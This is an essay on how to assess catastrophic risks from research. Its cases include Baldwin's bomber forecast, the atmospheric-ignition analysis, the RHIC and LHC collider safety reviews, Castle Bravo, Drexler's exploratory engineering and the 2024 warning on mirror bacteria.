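This happened in one of the best-known forecasts of the 1930s. On 10 November 1932 Stanley Baldwin, a former and future prime minister, told the House of Commons that nothing could protect the man in the street from bombing. He based this on a calculation (Baldwin 1932, *A Fear for the Future*). Bombers would fly at 20,000 feet or higher, so the defenders of a town would have to divide the air around it into sectors of ten to hundreds of cubic miles. He asked MPs to imagine 100 cubic miles of cloud and fog, and to work out how many aeroplanes it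 would take to have much chance of catching bombers flying through it. "It cannot be done," he said, and he concluded that "the bomber will always get through".

He didn't give the result of the sum, but it is easy to see how it would go. Suppose the pilot of a fighter can see a quarter of a mile in every direction. He can then watch a sphere of about 0.065 cubic miles, and it would take about 1,500 fighters to watch the whole 100 cubic miles at once. The argument has three steps:

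1. If defenders have to search the sky by eye, bombers will get through.
2. Defenders will always have to search the sky by eye.
3. Therefore bombers will always get through.

The calculation supports the first step, which is a conditional prediction and passes the test. Baldwin never stated the second step, but he needed it to say "always". It amounts to a claim about future knowledge, that no countermeasure will exist. Under the test, if somebody discovers how to locate an aircraft inside a cloud, the first step remains true but the conclusion no longer follows. If a ground station could tell pilots which cubic mile to search, about 15 fighters could watch that cubic mile.

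Somebody made this discovery a little over two years later. The UK Solar System Data Centre's short history, *1935*, says that Watson-Watt's proposal combined research already under way on measuring the distance to layers of the ionosphere, the electrically charged part of the upper atmosphere, with research on finding the direction of thunderstorms. On 26 February 1935 he and Wilkins tested the idea near the BBC's transmitter at Daventry, using a Heyford bomber as the target. The Science Museum Group's catalogue entry, *Storage box for radar apparatus used by R Watson-Watt in 1935*, says that their receiver, originally used for ionosphere measurements, responded to the bomber at 13 kilometres.

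In March 1936 an MP asked Baldwin, by then prime minister again, whether improvements in defence had "falsified" his statement. According to *Air defence* in Hansard, the official record of Parliament, he replied that "valuable progress has been made" and refused to give details. When another MP asked whether he had changed his mind, he said that a proper answer would require a speech. An assessor relying on published work would therefore have had little reason to give up the 1932 verdict, although the government already knew that one of the verdict's assumptions was doubtful.

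The introduction to *The Air Threat*, a reprint of the speech in Air & Space Forces Magazine, says that Baldwin was right because there was "as yet" no effective defence. This justifies his calculation but not his use of the word "always". Baldwin went further at the end of the speech, predicting that the next war would wipe out European civilisation and that air power would do more than any other force to bring this about (Hansard, 1932).

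Baldwin did take some account of future discoveries. In the same speech he called the possibilities of air warfare "incalculable and inconceivable". He also predicted that if governments limited the size of aeroplanes, scientists would start work on a bomb the size of a walnut with the power of a large one. He allowed for inventions that would help the attackers but for none that would help the defenders. His forecast therefore depended on a guess, which his calculation did not support, about which side would learn more.

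He could have said that bombers would get through unless somebody found a way to locate aircraft in cloud. That judgment passes the test and is more useful, because it identifies a discovery worth looking for. An assessor can often find such a missing condition by asking what discovery would make the verdict false. The question is especially worth asking when the verdict contains "always" or "never".

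Hidden assumptions can also make research look too safe. The judgment "If the organism escapes, doctors will be able to treat the infections" may be well supported if existing drugs work on the organism. Otherwise, it relies on the assumption that somebody will find a treatment in time.

Whether a prediction about a hazard requires assumptions about future knowledge depends partly on how much time people have to respond. The chain reaction in a nuclear bomb ends in about a millionth of a second, too soon for anyone to discover a way to interrupt it, so a conditional prediction about it needs no assumption about what people will learn. An epidemic lasts for months or years, which can be long enough for people to develop defences. In 2020 regulators authorised the first Covid-19 vaccines within a year of the publication of the virus's genome. Baldwin's forecast left even more time, since the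 war he feared did not begin for nearly seven years.

### How much detail a decision needs

It also isn't clear whether Baldwin meant only that some bombers would always get through or that defence was useless. Radar disproved only the second claim. It was vital against daytime raids in the Battle of Britain, according to IET Archives' *28 February 2015 80th anniversary of the birth of British radar* (2015), but defence at night required a radar that a fighter could carry. German bombers killed more than 40,000 people in Britain during the Blitz of 1940 and 1941.

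The weaker claim is safer because it says less. Rescher, in *Epistemetrics*, treats this as a general rule, which he names Duhem's Law after the French physicist Pierre Duhem:

s × d ≤ c,

where s is the security of a claim, meaning how well the evidence supports it, d is its detail, and c is a constant. His example is the height of a tree. We might estimate it at 25 feet, be quite sure that it is within 5 feet of that, and be virtually certain that it is within 10. We can be completely sure that it is between an inch and 100 yards. In *The problem of future knowledge* he applies the rule to forecasts of science. We can be confident that future science will predict and control nature better than ours does, but we can't know how it will do so.

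The formula works better as an illustration than as a measurement, because Rescher gives no unit of detail that applies to both trees and scientific discoveries. The constant also has to depend on the evidence, since someone with a tape measure can be both more precise and more certain about the tree. The rule sets only the maximum security for a given level of detail, so a vague forecast can still be badly supported, as the alchemists' prediction about gold was. Leaving out detail allows a forecast to be more secure, but the assessor still has to find evidence for it.

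The rule matters to a funder because many decisions need little detail. Rescher points out that we can decide to take an umbrella without knowing exactly how much rain will fall. A funder deciding whether to review a programme before each new stage may need to know only that it could lead to serious harm. Choosing a suitable laboratory requires more detail, such as whether an organism could spread through the air. To stockpile a vaccine, the funder needs to know which organism to protect people against, and if nobody has discovered that organism yet, identifying it requires a content prediction. An early judgment can therefore justify watching or pausing research well before it can justify precautions against a particular danger.

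A judgment can also be too vague to help with any decision. Rescher imagines answering a question about the population of Shanghai with "more than ten and less than ten billion", which is correct but useless. "Something harmful could come of this research" is also too vague, because it is true of nearly everything a funder supports. To help the funder choose, a judgment has to be true of some proposals and false of others. "This could lead to something that kills a million people" may be specific enough.

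When the British government set up the Tizard Committee, it needed to know only that a defence against bombers would be worth having and that no known law of nature ruled one out. It did not need to know the range of a radar until it had to decide where to build the stations.

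## Setting upper limits from physical law

Popper's examples of natural laws stated as prohibitions include the ban on perpetual motion machines and a more everyday one, which Knowt's study notes *Popper 1944* record as "You can't carry water in a sieve." An engineer can learn from such a law what not to attempt, but no one can use it to predict what she will achieve instead. It is still very useful for judging hazards because it will limit engineers in 2100 as firmly as it does today, so an assessor can rely on it without predicting what future researchers will discover.

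Popper's sieve example also shows how a prohibition can mislead. It holds for liquid water and ordinary kitchen sieves, but a sieve can carry ice, and a fine mesh coated with wax will hold a shallow layer of liquid water because surface tension keeps it from passing through the holes. Anyone who relies on a prohibition needs to know which of its conditions come from the physical law and which only describe familiar cases.

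Physicists have set upper limits on catastrophe by calculating from known laws and by looking for places where the conditions of an experiment already occur naturally.

### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

During the Manhattan Project, Edward Teller raised the possibility that the first atomic bomb would set fire to the atmosphere. Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* describes the worry, drawing on a 1991 interview with Hans Bethe, who headed the project's theoretical division. Atomic nuclei repel one another, but very hot nuclei collide hard enough to fuse, and the fusion of light nuclei releases energy. If the explosion made nitrogen nuclei in the surrounding air fuse, and the heat from that fusion made nitrogen in the next layer of air fuse too, the reaction might spread around the planet.

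In August 1946 Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller argued against this in a secret Los Alamos report, LA-602. A fire spreads only if each newly heated region gains energy faster than it loses it, so they compared the two rates. Where they lacked a measurement, they assumed something worse than they expected.

1. They took the reaction between two nitrogen nuclei as the most dangerous one in air, and assumed that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV).
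2. Nobody had measured how often colliding nitrogen nuclei react, so they assumed that the nuclei react whenever they touch.
3. The energy released heats the nuclei, which heat the electrons around them. Hot electrons emit radiation as they pass nuclei, and because air is so transparent, the radiation escapes.
4. Dividing the rate of loss by the rate of gain gives a *safety factor*. The burning cannot sustain itself while this factor is above 1.

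The safety factor stayed above 1 at every temperature, but it fell as the air became hotter, to a minimum of about 1.6 just beyond 10 MeV (more than 100 billion degrees). That margin is thin when the whole atmosphere is at stake, even though the assumptions exaggerated the danger.

The three physicists had two further reasons for confidence. First, no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air. The products of the reactions travel about 57 metres before giving up their energy, so they would escape from a smaller fireball. Heating just the nuclei in a ball of air of that radius to 10 MeV would take the complete fission of more than 1,000 tonnes of uranium, and the bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium. Second, in a very large fireball, light would collide with hot electrons on its way out and carry off still more of their energy, which would put out the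 burning within a few hundred metres.

Only some of this reasoning applies to later inventions. In 1946 nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb work, and Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the successful design in 1951. The comparison of rates already applied to their bomb, because it covered every temperature a bomb could produce. The argument about size did not apply to future bombs, since somebody might build larger ones.

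Konopinski, Marvin and Teller concluded only that no self-propagating chain of reactions "is likely to be started", according to their report's abstract, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. At the end of the report, they allowed for "some other less simple mode of burning" and called for more work because the argument was complex and lacked good experimental foundations. They also warned that a reaction that died out after a few hundred metres might still do worldwide damage through shock and radioactive contamination.

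Earlier that year Percy Bridgman, an authority on high-pressure physics, had worried that an underwater bomb test might ignite the sea. He wrote that even the best human intellect "has not imagination enough to envisage what might happen" in new territory. This is close to Popper's point about future knowledge, and comparing the rates of energy gain and loss answers it only in part. Any reaction that spreads must gain more energy than it loses, including reactions that nobody has imagined. But to estimate the gain, the physicists had to list the reactions they knew.

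In 1979 Thomas Weaver and Lowell Wood, at the Livermore laboratory in California, calculated what it would take to ignite the oceans. The water would need about twenty times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, as it contains, and somebody would have to set off a bomb of 20 million megatons in it. These figures are more helpful to a decision-maker than the word "impossible" alone, because they show how far we are from the danger.

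### Collisions that nature has already made

Particle colliders are a harder case, because physicists build them partly to find things that existing theory doesn't predict. In 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory was about to start its Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which smashes gold nuclei together, the laboratory's director asked a committee to review the "disaster scenarios" that people had begun to discuss. *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) considered three: a black hole that swallows the Earth, a change in the structure of empty space that spreads at the speed of light, and a particle that converts ordinary matter into something else.

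They dealt with black holes by calculation. If a mass M occupies a region of size R, the ratio

2GM / Rc²,

where G is Newton's gravitational constant and c is the speed of light, shows how close it is to becoming a black hole. At a ratio of 1, light can't escape. Jaffe and colleagues assumed that all the energy of a RHIC collision was squeezed into the smallest region the colliding nuclei could define, and reported a ratio of 10⁻²². They saw no point in refining the estimate.

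Calculation was less help with empty space. Some theories allow it to exist in more than one state, and a violent enough disturbance might tip our region of the universe into a state of lower energy. Nobody knew the relevant physics well enough to rule this out. Jaffe and colleagues therefore used cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, mostly atomic nuclei. Following a method that Piet Hut and Martin Rees had devised in 1983, they estimated that about 10⁴⁷ collisions between iron nuclei, at energies comparable to RHIC's, had occurred where we would have felt the consequences by now. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in its planned ten years. If nature has made 10⁴⁷ of them without a disaster, the chance that RHIC's would cause one is at most roughly

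2 × 10¹¹ / 10⁴⁷ = 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

This argument depends on iron being a fair substitute for gold, but not on any theory of how empty space might change. Gold and similarly heavy nuclei are about 100,000 times rarer than iron in cosmic rays, so collisions between two of them are ten billion times rarer, and the limit based on those collisions is 2 × 10⁻²⁶.

The committee had the most trouble with the third scenario. Ordinary nuclei contain two kinds of quark, called up and down. Some physicists have speculated that matter that also contains a third kind, the strange quark, might be more stable. A small lump of this matter, called a *strangelet*, would be harmless if it had a positive charge, because electrons would surround it and keep other nuclei away. A negatively charged strangelet would attract and absorb nuclei, and might keep growing until it had converted the Earth into strange matter.

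The Moon provides a test because it has no atmosphere and its surface is rich in iron. Iron nuclei from space strike iron nuclei there about 6 × 10¹⁰ times a second at energies that older accelerators could reach. That is about 10²⁸ collisions in the Moon's lifetime, none of which has turned it into strange matter. Jaffe and colleagues had to allow for strangelets that broke up before they came to rest in the lunar soil. The resulting limits depend heavily on which collisions one counts as comparable to RHIC's.

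| Collisions on the Moon | Upper limit on the chance of disaster during RHIC's life |
|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerators' energies | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerators' energies | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 10⁻⁵ |
| Gold on iron, at RHIC's energies | 1 |

A limit of 1 rules nothing out. The collisions most like RHIC's are also the rarest, so requiring a close resemblance leaves little or no evidence. Jaffe and colleagues took the first row very seriously because theory suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets and that iron was heavy enough.

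Arnon Dar, Alvaro De Rújula and Ulrich Heinz considered pairs of cosmic rays that collide nearly head-on in interstellar space, where a strangelet could be produced almost at rest, as it might be at RHIC. Gas clouds would sweep it up and carry it into a new star, and the star's conversion would look like a supernova. Astronomers see only a few supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years, which limits the chance of disaster at RHIC to about 2 × 10⁻⁸. But this limit also has a gap, because it doesn't cover short-lived strangelets. One that lived for a ten-millionth of a second could come to rest near a collider and begin to grow, but in space it would decay millions of years before it reached a star.

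Jaffe and colleagues thought such a strangelet was contrived, but admitted that there is "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk from strangelets. Their confidence rested on theory, according to which small strangelets are unstable, negatively charged ones are very unlikely, and the heat of a collision makes it a very poor place to produce one.

### Slow black holes and dense stars

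The Large Hadron Collider (LHC), at CERN near Geneva, raised the question again at higher energies. Its two proton beams meet head-on, with a combined energy of 14 trillion electronvolts (TeV) per collision. A cosmic ray that hits a stationary proton needs far more energy to match this, because most of its energy goes into carrying the products forward. If M is the collision energy to be matched and m is the rest energy of a proton, the cosmic ray needs about

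M² / 2m,

which comes to 10¹⁷ electronvolts. Using the measured rate of such cosmic rays, Ellis, Giudice and colleagues (2008), in *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions*, calculated that more than 3 × 10²² of them have struck the Earth. Nature has thus run the LHC's entire planned programme about 100,000 times on this planet, and some 10³¹ times in the visible universe.

Cosmic-ray collisions with the Earth are as violent as the LHC's, but their products move faster. At the LHC, two equal beams meet head-on, so a heavy product can emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. The same product of a cosmic-ray collision would continue at almost the speed of light and cross the Earth in about 0.04 seconds. The Earth's survival is therefore good evidence that fast products do no harm as they pass through, but much weaker evidence that slow products would be harmless if they stayed.

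Under Einstein's theory of gravity, the LHC cannot make black holes, but some newer theories add extra dimensions of space in which gravity becomes much stronger at very short distances. If one of these theories is right, the LHC might produce microscopic black holes. Stephen Hawking's work implies that they would evaporate almost at once, but Ellis and colleagues acknowledged that no experiment had been sensitive enough to detect this evaporation directly. A few physicists had also questioned whether it always happens.

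Giddings and Mangano (2008), in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*, therefore assumed that Hawking was wrong and asked what would follow.

1. Most of the black holes would start with an electric charge. Matter slows a charged black hole as it slows any other charged particle, so the Earth would stop those with masses up to about 7 TeV and the Sun would stop heavier ones. Cosmic rays would have been leaving them inside both bodies for billions of years, and both are still here.
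2. Perhaps the black holes lose their charge but somehow don't evaporate. A fast neutral one would hit about one particle on its way through the Earth and carry on. White dwarfs and neutron stars, the dense remains of dead stars, could stop it.
3. The growth of a trapped black hole depends on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong short-range form to its familiar one. If this distance is below about 200 ångströms (20 millionths of a millimetre), a black hole inside the Earth would grow too slowly to matter before the Sun dies.
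4. If the distance is above about 15 ångströms, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers know to be a billion years old or more.

The two ranges overlap, so at any distance where the black holes would threaten the Earth, they would also threaten the stars. Giddings and Mangano also assumed that the black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars, and both assumptions make the LHC look more dangerous.

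Each more powerful machine needs its own limit. Sokolov and Pshirkov repeated the analysis for a proposed 100 TeV collider in *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (2016). A cosmic ray needs about fifty times as much energy to match that machine as to match the LHC, by the formula above, and such cosmic rays are much rarer. Sokolov and Pshirkov excluded stable charged black holes, but for neutral ones they had to consider previously unstudied ways that stars might acquire them.

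### The reaction missing from Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, in the Marshall Islands. Its designers at Los Alamos expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons, but it produced 15. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

The fuel contained lithium-6, which the designers knew would take part in the explosion, and lithium-7, which they treated as inert. But energetic neutrons split the lithium-7 and produced more fuel for fusion. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) cites the test as a failure in a "hard" science by people who knew that the stakes were high.

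Castle Bravo exceeded its designers' estimate of what the bomb would do, not an upper limit set by physical law. To set such a limit, they would have had to assume that every nucleus in the device, including those they thought inert, reacted in whatever way releases the most energy. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had done something similar with nitrogen. The limit would have been far above 15 megatons and of little use to anyone planning the test, but the islanders would have been safer if somebody had calculated it and evacuated them accordingly.

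Ord and colleagues distinguish three places where an argument about risk can go wrong. The *theory* is the general physics, the *model* applies it to the case, and the *calculation* produces the number. Castle Bravo was a failure of the model, because the physics was sound but the designers had left out a reaction. Lord Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age was a failure of the theory. In the nineteenth century he calculated from the flow of heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, less than a hundredth of its real age. Nobody then knew about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within.

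Slips in calculation are the most ordinary failures. Ord and colleagues point to hospitals, where about 1 to 2 percent of drug doses are wrong even though lives depend on the arithmetic. The RHIC review by Jaffe and colleagues appears to contain such a slip. It gives the mass and size used to work out how close a collision comes to forming a black hole, but these figures yield a ratio of about 3 × 10⁻³³, not the reported 10⁻²². The correct figure is even more reassuring, so the conclusion stands, but another slip could make a risk look smaller than it is. Three of the limits from the Moon are also ten times weaker in Adrian Kent's critique, *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, than in the review by Jaffe and colleagues.

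### The chance that the argument is wrong

A safety report that puts the risk of disaster at one in a billion gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. Ord and colleagues correct for the possibility that it isn't. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. Then

P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A),

where P(X | A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose that the report gives a risk of one in a billion, that one such argument in a thousand has a serious flaw, and that the risk is one in ten thousand if this argument is flawed. The corrected risk is

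(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³) ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷,

or about one in ten million, a hundred times the stated figure. Nearly all of it comes from the second term.

Making the stated risk smaller therefore soon stops reducing the corrected risk by much. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) recounts a talk at Oxford in which Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Replacing one in a billion with 10⁻⁴⁰ in the example lowers the corrected risk only from 1.01 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.00 × 10⁻⁷. The funder would gain far more from a second check of the argument.

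The chance of a serious flaw may be higher than one in a thousand. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model of biomedical journals in which editors would retract between one and ten papers in a thousand if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. The argument in the paper by Dar, De Rújula and Heinz needs about thirty steps. If each step has a one in ten thousand chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument is about three in a thousand.

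Experts missed a flaw in the safety case for RHIC, which Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out in 2005, when the collider had been running for five years. The Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems, because nobody would be here to study the Earth if it had been destroyed. Even if collisions often destroyed planets, every observer would live on one that happened to survive. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by using the date the Earth formed. If planets seldom lasted long, most observers should live on planets that formed early in the history of the universe, but the Earth formed fairly late. From this they calculated that the risk was below 10⁻¹² a year. The survival of white dwarfs, which is used as evidence about black holes, doesn't have this flaw, since we would still be here to notice if distant ones had vanished.

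The correction depends most on the number that is hardest to estimate, the risk if the argument is flawed. For the LHC, Ord and colleagues supposed that people would accept a risk equivalent to 1,000 expected deaths. If the safety argument had a one in ten thousand chance of being flawed, then the chance that the LHC would destroy a world of 6.5 billion people if the argument were flawed would have to be below 0.15 percent. They thought it overconfident to assume a figure that low without a substantial argument.

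Jaffe and colleagues would probably have disagreed. They argued that an assumption that invalidates the limit from the Moon doesn't make a dangerous strangelet more likely. This holds if the error is in the lunar calculation, because the theoretical reasons against strangelets would be unaffected and the risk could still be tiny. But if the error were in the theory, several reassuring arguments might fail together. The assessor should therefore ask what would remain if each part of the argument failed, instead of assigning one number to "a flaw".

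Independent arguments help for the same reason. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. Giddings and Mangano come close to this, because their argument from stars is needed only if black holes neither evaporate nor keep their charge. But their arguments are not fully independent, since the two that use astronomical bodies both rely on estimates of how often cosmic rays would make black holes.

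Critics have complained that the correction would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues answer that no plausible mechanism connects dropping a pencil with the end of the world, so *not* dropping it seems equally likely to cause a disaster and the two risks cancel out. This argument works for pencils but less well for unexplored research. In 1934, for example, Fermi's colleagues in Rome knew of no plausible mechanism that connected uranium with a bomb.

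### What new physics could overturn

Kelvin's estimate, like Gamow's figure for the splitting of uranium, assumed nothing about future findings, and new physics overturned it anyway.

A limit drawn from physical law is most secure under conditions that people have already tested and least secure when it extends the law far beyond them, because a new theory has to agree with the old one wherever experiments have confirmed it. Einstein's theory of gravity replaced Newton's, but engineers still use Newton's to design bridges. Teller made this point about extrapolation to Fermi in October 1945. He thought that the risk of igniting the atmosphere had been greater at the first atomic test than it would be with a hydrogen bomb, because the physicists had relied on "longer extrapolations from known facts" for the first test.

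The colliders provide a more recent example. When Jaffe and colleagues estimated the effects of gravity at RHIC, they called an accelerator that could approach the strength needed for quantum gravity "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. In 2001 Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg proposed using black holes made in accelerators to test Hawking's theory. Their proposal relied on extra dimensions, for which the LHC has since found no evidence, so the estimate by Jaffe and colleagues may well be correct. But it assumed that gravity keeps its familiar strength down to distances far shorter than any experiment had tested, and within two years physicists were seriously considering that it might not.

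Limits based on observation hold up better under such changes, because cosmic-ray collisions follow the true laws of physics whether or not anybody knows them. For example, if space has ten dimensions, it already had ten when cosmic rays struck the Moon. When new theories of gravity made the calculation for black holes inadequate, the argument from cosmic rays only had to be extended to slow particles and dense stars.

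We still need some theory to set these limits, because we have to decide which natural events are similar enough to collider collisions. Jaffe and colleagues give the example of a batter hitting a fastball, a collision with far more total energy than any at RHIC. It is no guide to RHIC's safety because the energy is spread through a whole ball instead of being concentrated in a space the size of a nucleus. We know from physical theory that this concentration matters. A future discovery could show that some other difference matters, as the speed of the collision products turned out to. An observation-based limit fails only if new physics makes a collider differ from nature in a way that affects the risk, whereas a calculated limit can fail if new physics changes any law the calculation depends on.

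### Why biology and software offer few limits

Both methods work well for bombs and colliders because the feared harm requires an extreme quantity, such as a temperature of 100 billion degrees or a very high energy in a tiny space. Physicists can calculate or measure such quantities without knowing how anyone will try to reach them. In biology, harm usually depends on how ordinary materials are arranged. A deadly virus contains the same elements as a harmless one and needs no more energy, so biologists can't use a conservation law to distinguish them.

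Conservation laws limit how many people a given amount of toxin can kill. A laboratory that holds 500 lethal doses of a poison cannot kill more than about 500 people with it, whatever anyone later discovers about how it works. But a virus copies itself using materials in its host. If each infected person infects two others, a single case leads to more than eight billion new cases at the thirty-third step, and no law of physics prevents the virus from infecting everyone.

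Biology also has natural precedents for some experiments. An influenza virus has a genome of about 13,500 letters, which allows some 40,000 single-letter changes, and copying errors are so frequent that most of these changes must arise repeatedly in a large outbreak. A laboratory that makes one of them is repeating something that has already happened in nature, though perhaps in a different host. Such precedents are evidence, but they cover only a tiny part of what laboratories could make. A stretch of DNA only 100 letters long has about 10⁶⁰ possible sequences. If each of the Earth's roughly 10³⁰ bacteria had tried a new sequence every second for four billion years, they would have tried fewer than one in ten trillion of them. A laboratory can also make an organism without the line of ancestors, each able to live and reproduce, that evolution requires.

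Natural history is less reassuring about pathogens than the Moon's survival is about particle collisions. Cosmic rays have never destroyed a planet, as far as anyone knows, but plague killed at least a third of Europe's people in the fourteenth century. An assessor therefore can't cite an absence of natural catastrophes as proof that a new pathogen is safe.

Even this sort of evidence is missing for software, because nothing in nature has been running computer programs for billions of years. Physical law sets a minimum for the energy a computer uses when it erases a bit of information, but that minimum is too small to rule out any program that anyone would worry about, such as one of a few thousand bytes that can erase the files on every computer it reaches.

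The practical limits on software come from the equipment it controls. No program can make a pump move more water than its motor allows, so an engineer can fit a small motor and limit the flooding that any present or future program could cause, without reading any code. She can't set such a limit for a program that sends messages over the internet, because its effects depend on every machine and person that receives them.

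## Showing that a danger is possible before anyone can build it

When no physical law rules out a danger, an assessor can try to show that known laws permit it. This is a *feasibility argument*, and it leaves open how anyone would make the thing. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, a Russian schoolteacher, published one about spaceflight. A rocket that burns its fuel gains a speed of

u ln(m₀ / m₁),

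where u is the speed of its exhaust, m₀ is its mass with full tanks and m₁ is its mass with empty ones. To reach orbit, a rocket has to gain about 9.4 kilometres per second, allowing for gravity and air resistance. Hydrogen burning in oxygen gives an exhaust speed of about 4.5 kilometres per second, so the rocket must be about eight times as heavy full as empty. No law forbids that. The argument also survives a large error, because an exhaust speed of only 3 raises the ratio to 23, which a rocket can still achieve by dropping empty tanks on the way up.

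The first satellite reached orbit in 1957. Nobody could have used the formula to predict that date, or that the engines would burn kerosene instead of hydrogen.

### Exploratory engineering

The American engineer Eric Drexler turned this kind of reasoning into a general method, which he called *exploratory engineering*. Most engineers need a design that a factory can make now at a price somebody will pay. Drexler's explorer asks only whether a design would work if somebody could build it, and can therefore afford to be wasteful:

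1. Use only well-tested laws, and assume no new discoveries.
2. Where a quantity is uncertain, assume a value worse than the likely one.
3. Leave wide margins, so that the design still works if several estimates are wrong.
4. Make no claim about when anyone will build the thing, or how.

The result sets a minimum for what future engineers could do. They may do far better with designs nobody has thought of, but the explorer doesn't need to know those designs, so Popper's argument doesn't apply.

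Drexler used the method on machines that would build products by putting reactive molecules exactly where they were wanted. In *Engines of Creation* (1986) he also warned that such machines, if they could copy themselves, might escape and consume the living world. His technical book *Nanosystems* (1992) supplied calculations. One obvious worry was that heat would shake the machine's arm too much for it to hit its target. The typical size of the shaking is

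√(kT / s),

where k is Boltzmann's constant, T is the temperature and s is the stiffness of the arm. At room temperature, an arm with a stiffness of 10 newtons per metre shakes by about 0.02 nanometres. Neighbouring carbon atoms in diamond are 0.15 nanometres apart, so the arm would have to stray by nearly four times its typical shake to end up closer to the wrong atom, which would happen about once in 7,000 tries. Making the arm four times as stiff halves the shaking and cuts the errors to fewer than one in a trillion. An explorer would assume the stiffer arm, since nobody has to pay for it yet.

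### Smalley's fingers

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, argued in Scientific American in 2001 that Drexler's machines could never work. He reasoned that a chemical reaction depends on all the atoms around the one the machine is moving, and that the machine would need more fingers than there is room for to control them all. The fingers would also stick to whatever they held, because they too would be made of atoms.

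Drexler replied that his design had no such fingers and would bring two reactive molecules together in the right position and let them react, much as a ribosome does when it assembles a protein in a cell. In a 2003 exchange in Chemical & Engineering News, Smalley accepted that something like a ribosome could do precise chemistry. But ribosomes work in water, and he doubted that a machine limited to reactions in water could make steel or a silicon chip. Drexler answered that his machines would work without water.

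Drexler was right about the fingers, but Smalley's question about water was the stronger objection. Ribosomes are excellent evidence that molecular machines can build things in water. They are weaker evidence for machines that resemble them less, so the case for a dry machine has to rest almost entirely on calculation. Experiments have since supported single steps. In 2003, for example, physicists in Osaka used a microscope tip to pull one silicon atom out of a surface and put another back, by mechanical force alone. A US National Research Council committee reviewed the whole proposal in 2006 and concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency that such machines might reach. Nobody has built one since, but this doesn't refute Drexler, because he didn't say when one would be built.

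The case for the danger turned out to be weaker than the case that the machine was possible. In 2004 Drexler and Chris Phoenix pointed out that a molecular factory doesn't need parts that move around and copy themselves. Somebody would have to build those deliberately, and we can't predict from physics whether anyone will want to.

### Deutsch's thesis

In *The Beginning of Infinity*, David Deutsch argues more generally that people can achieve anything the laws of nature don't forbid, given the right knowledge. If the laws permitted some change but nobody could ever bring it about, whatever they knew, that failure would be a testable regularity in nature. It would therefore be a law itself, and the laws would forbid the change after all.

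One can object that this stretches the word "law". Some permitted things may need more energy or time than anyone will ever have, and if every such shortage counts as a law, the thesis is nearly true by definition. Even if Deutsch is right, an assessor still has to find out whether the laws permit a particular thing. The thesis also leaves out how long the knowledge will take to acquire, what it will cost and whether anyone will look for it. It applies to defences as well as dangers, so if a deadly organism is achievable, a defence against it probably is too, though Deutsch doesn't promise that people will find the defence in time.

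### Mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules are *chiral*, meaning they differ from their mirror images as a left hand differs from a right. All known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed components. A mirror bacterium would have the mirror image of each of these molecules. None exists, and evolution can't produce one from existing life, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to be reversed at once.

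In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against making mirror bacteria. *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe et al., 2024) summarized a 299-page technical report that several of them released at the same time. They had no mirror bacterium to study, so they reasoned from chemistry, immunology and ecology.

| Claim | Evidence | What they had to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A mirror bacterium could live | Ordinary bacteria live, and chemistry works the same way in mirror image | Very little |
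| It could feed itself outdoors | Many bacteria grow on nutrients that have no handedness | How well it would grow in soil or in a body |
| Immune systems would largely miss it | Mirror proteins resist being cut up for inspection and don't reliably trigger antibodies | That a whole cell would escape as single proteins do |
| It could infect many species | Bacteria often leak through skin and gut, and immune defences normally clear them | That these defences would fail, and that the growth would then do serious harm |
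| It would escape its natural enemies | Viruses that attack bacteria rely on handed molecules | That many predators would fail too |
| It could spread around the world | Some invasive species spread when they have few predators | Nearly everything |

The first claim is an unusually strong feasibility argument. Drexler's dry machine only partly resembled a ribosome, whereas a mirror bacterium would be the exact reflection of an ordinary one. The forces that govern chemistry act the same way on a molecule and its mirror image. The weak nuclear force does not, but its effect on molecules is so small that nobody has measured it yet. Left alone with suitable food, the mirror bacterium should be just as healthy as the original.

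We can't rely on the symmetry once the mirror bacterium interacts with ordinary life, because the body it infects is not reversed. Every row of the table from the third down concerns such an interaction, and none of these has an exact counterpart in ordinary biology.

Adamala and colleagues called their analysis "necessarily uncertain" and gave no probability. They wrote that mirror bacteria would "likely" evade many immune defences, but said only that they "cannot rule out" lethal infections across a substantial fraction of plant and animal species. One of them, the biochemist Michael Kay, said in a statement that appears in IFLScience's *What are mirror bacteria and are they a threat to humanity* that there wasn't enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

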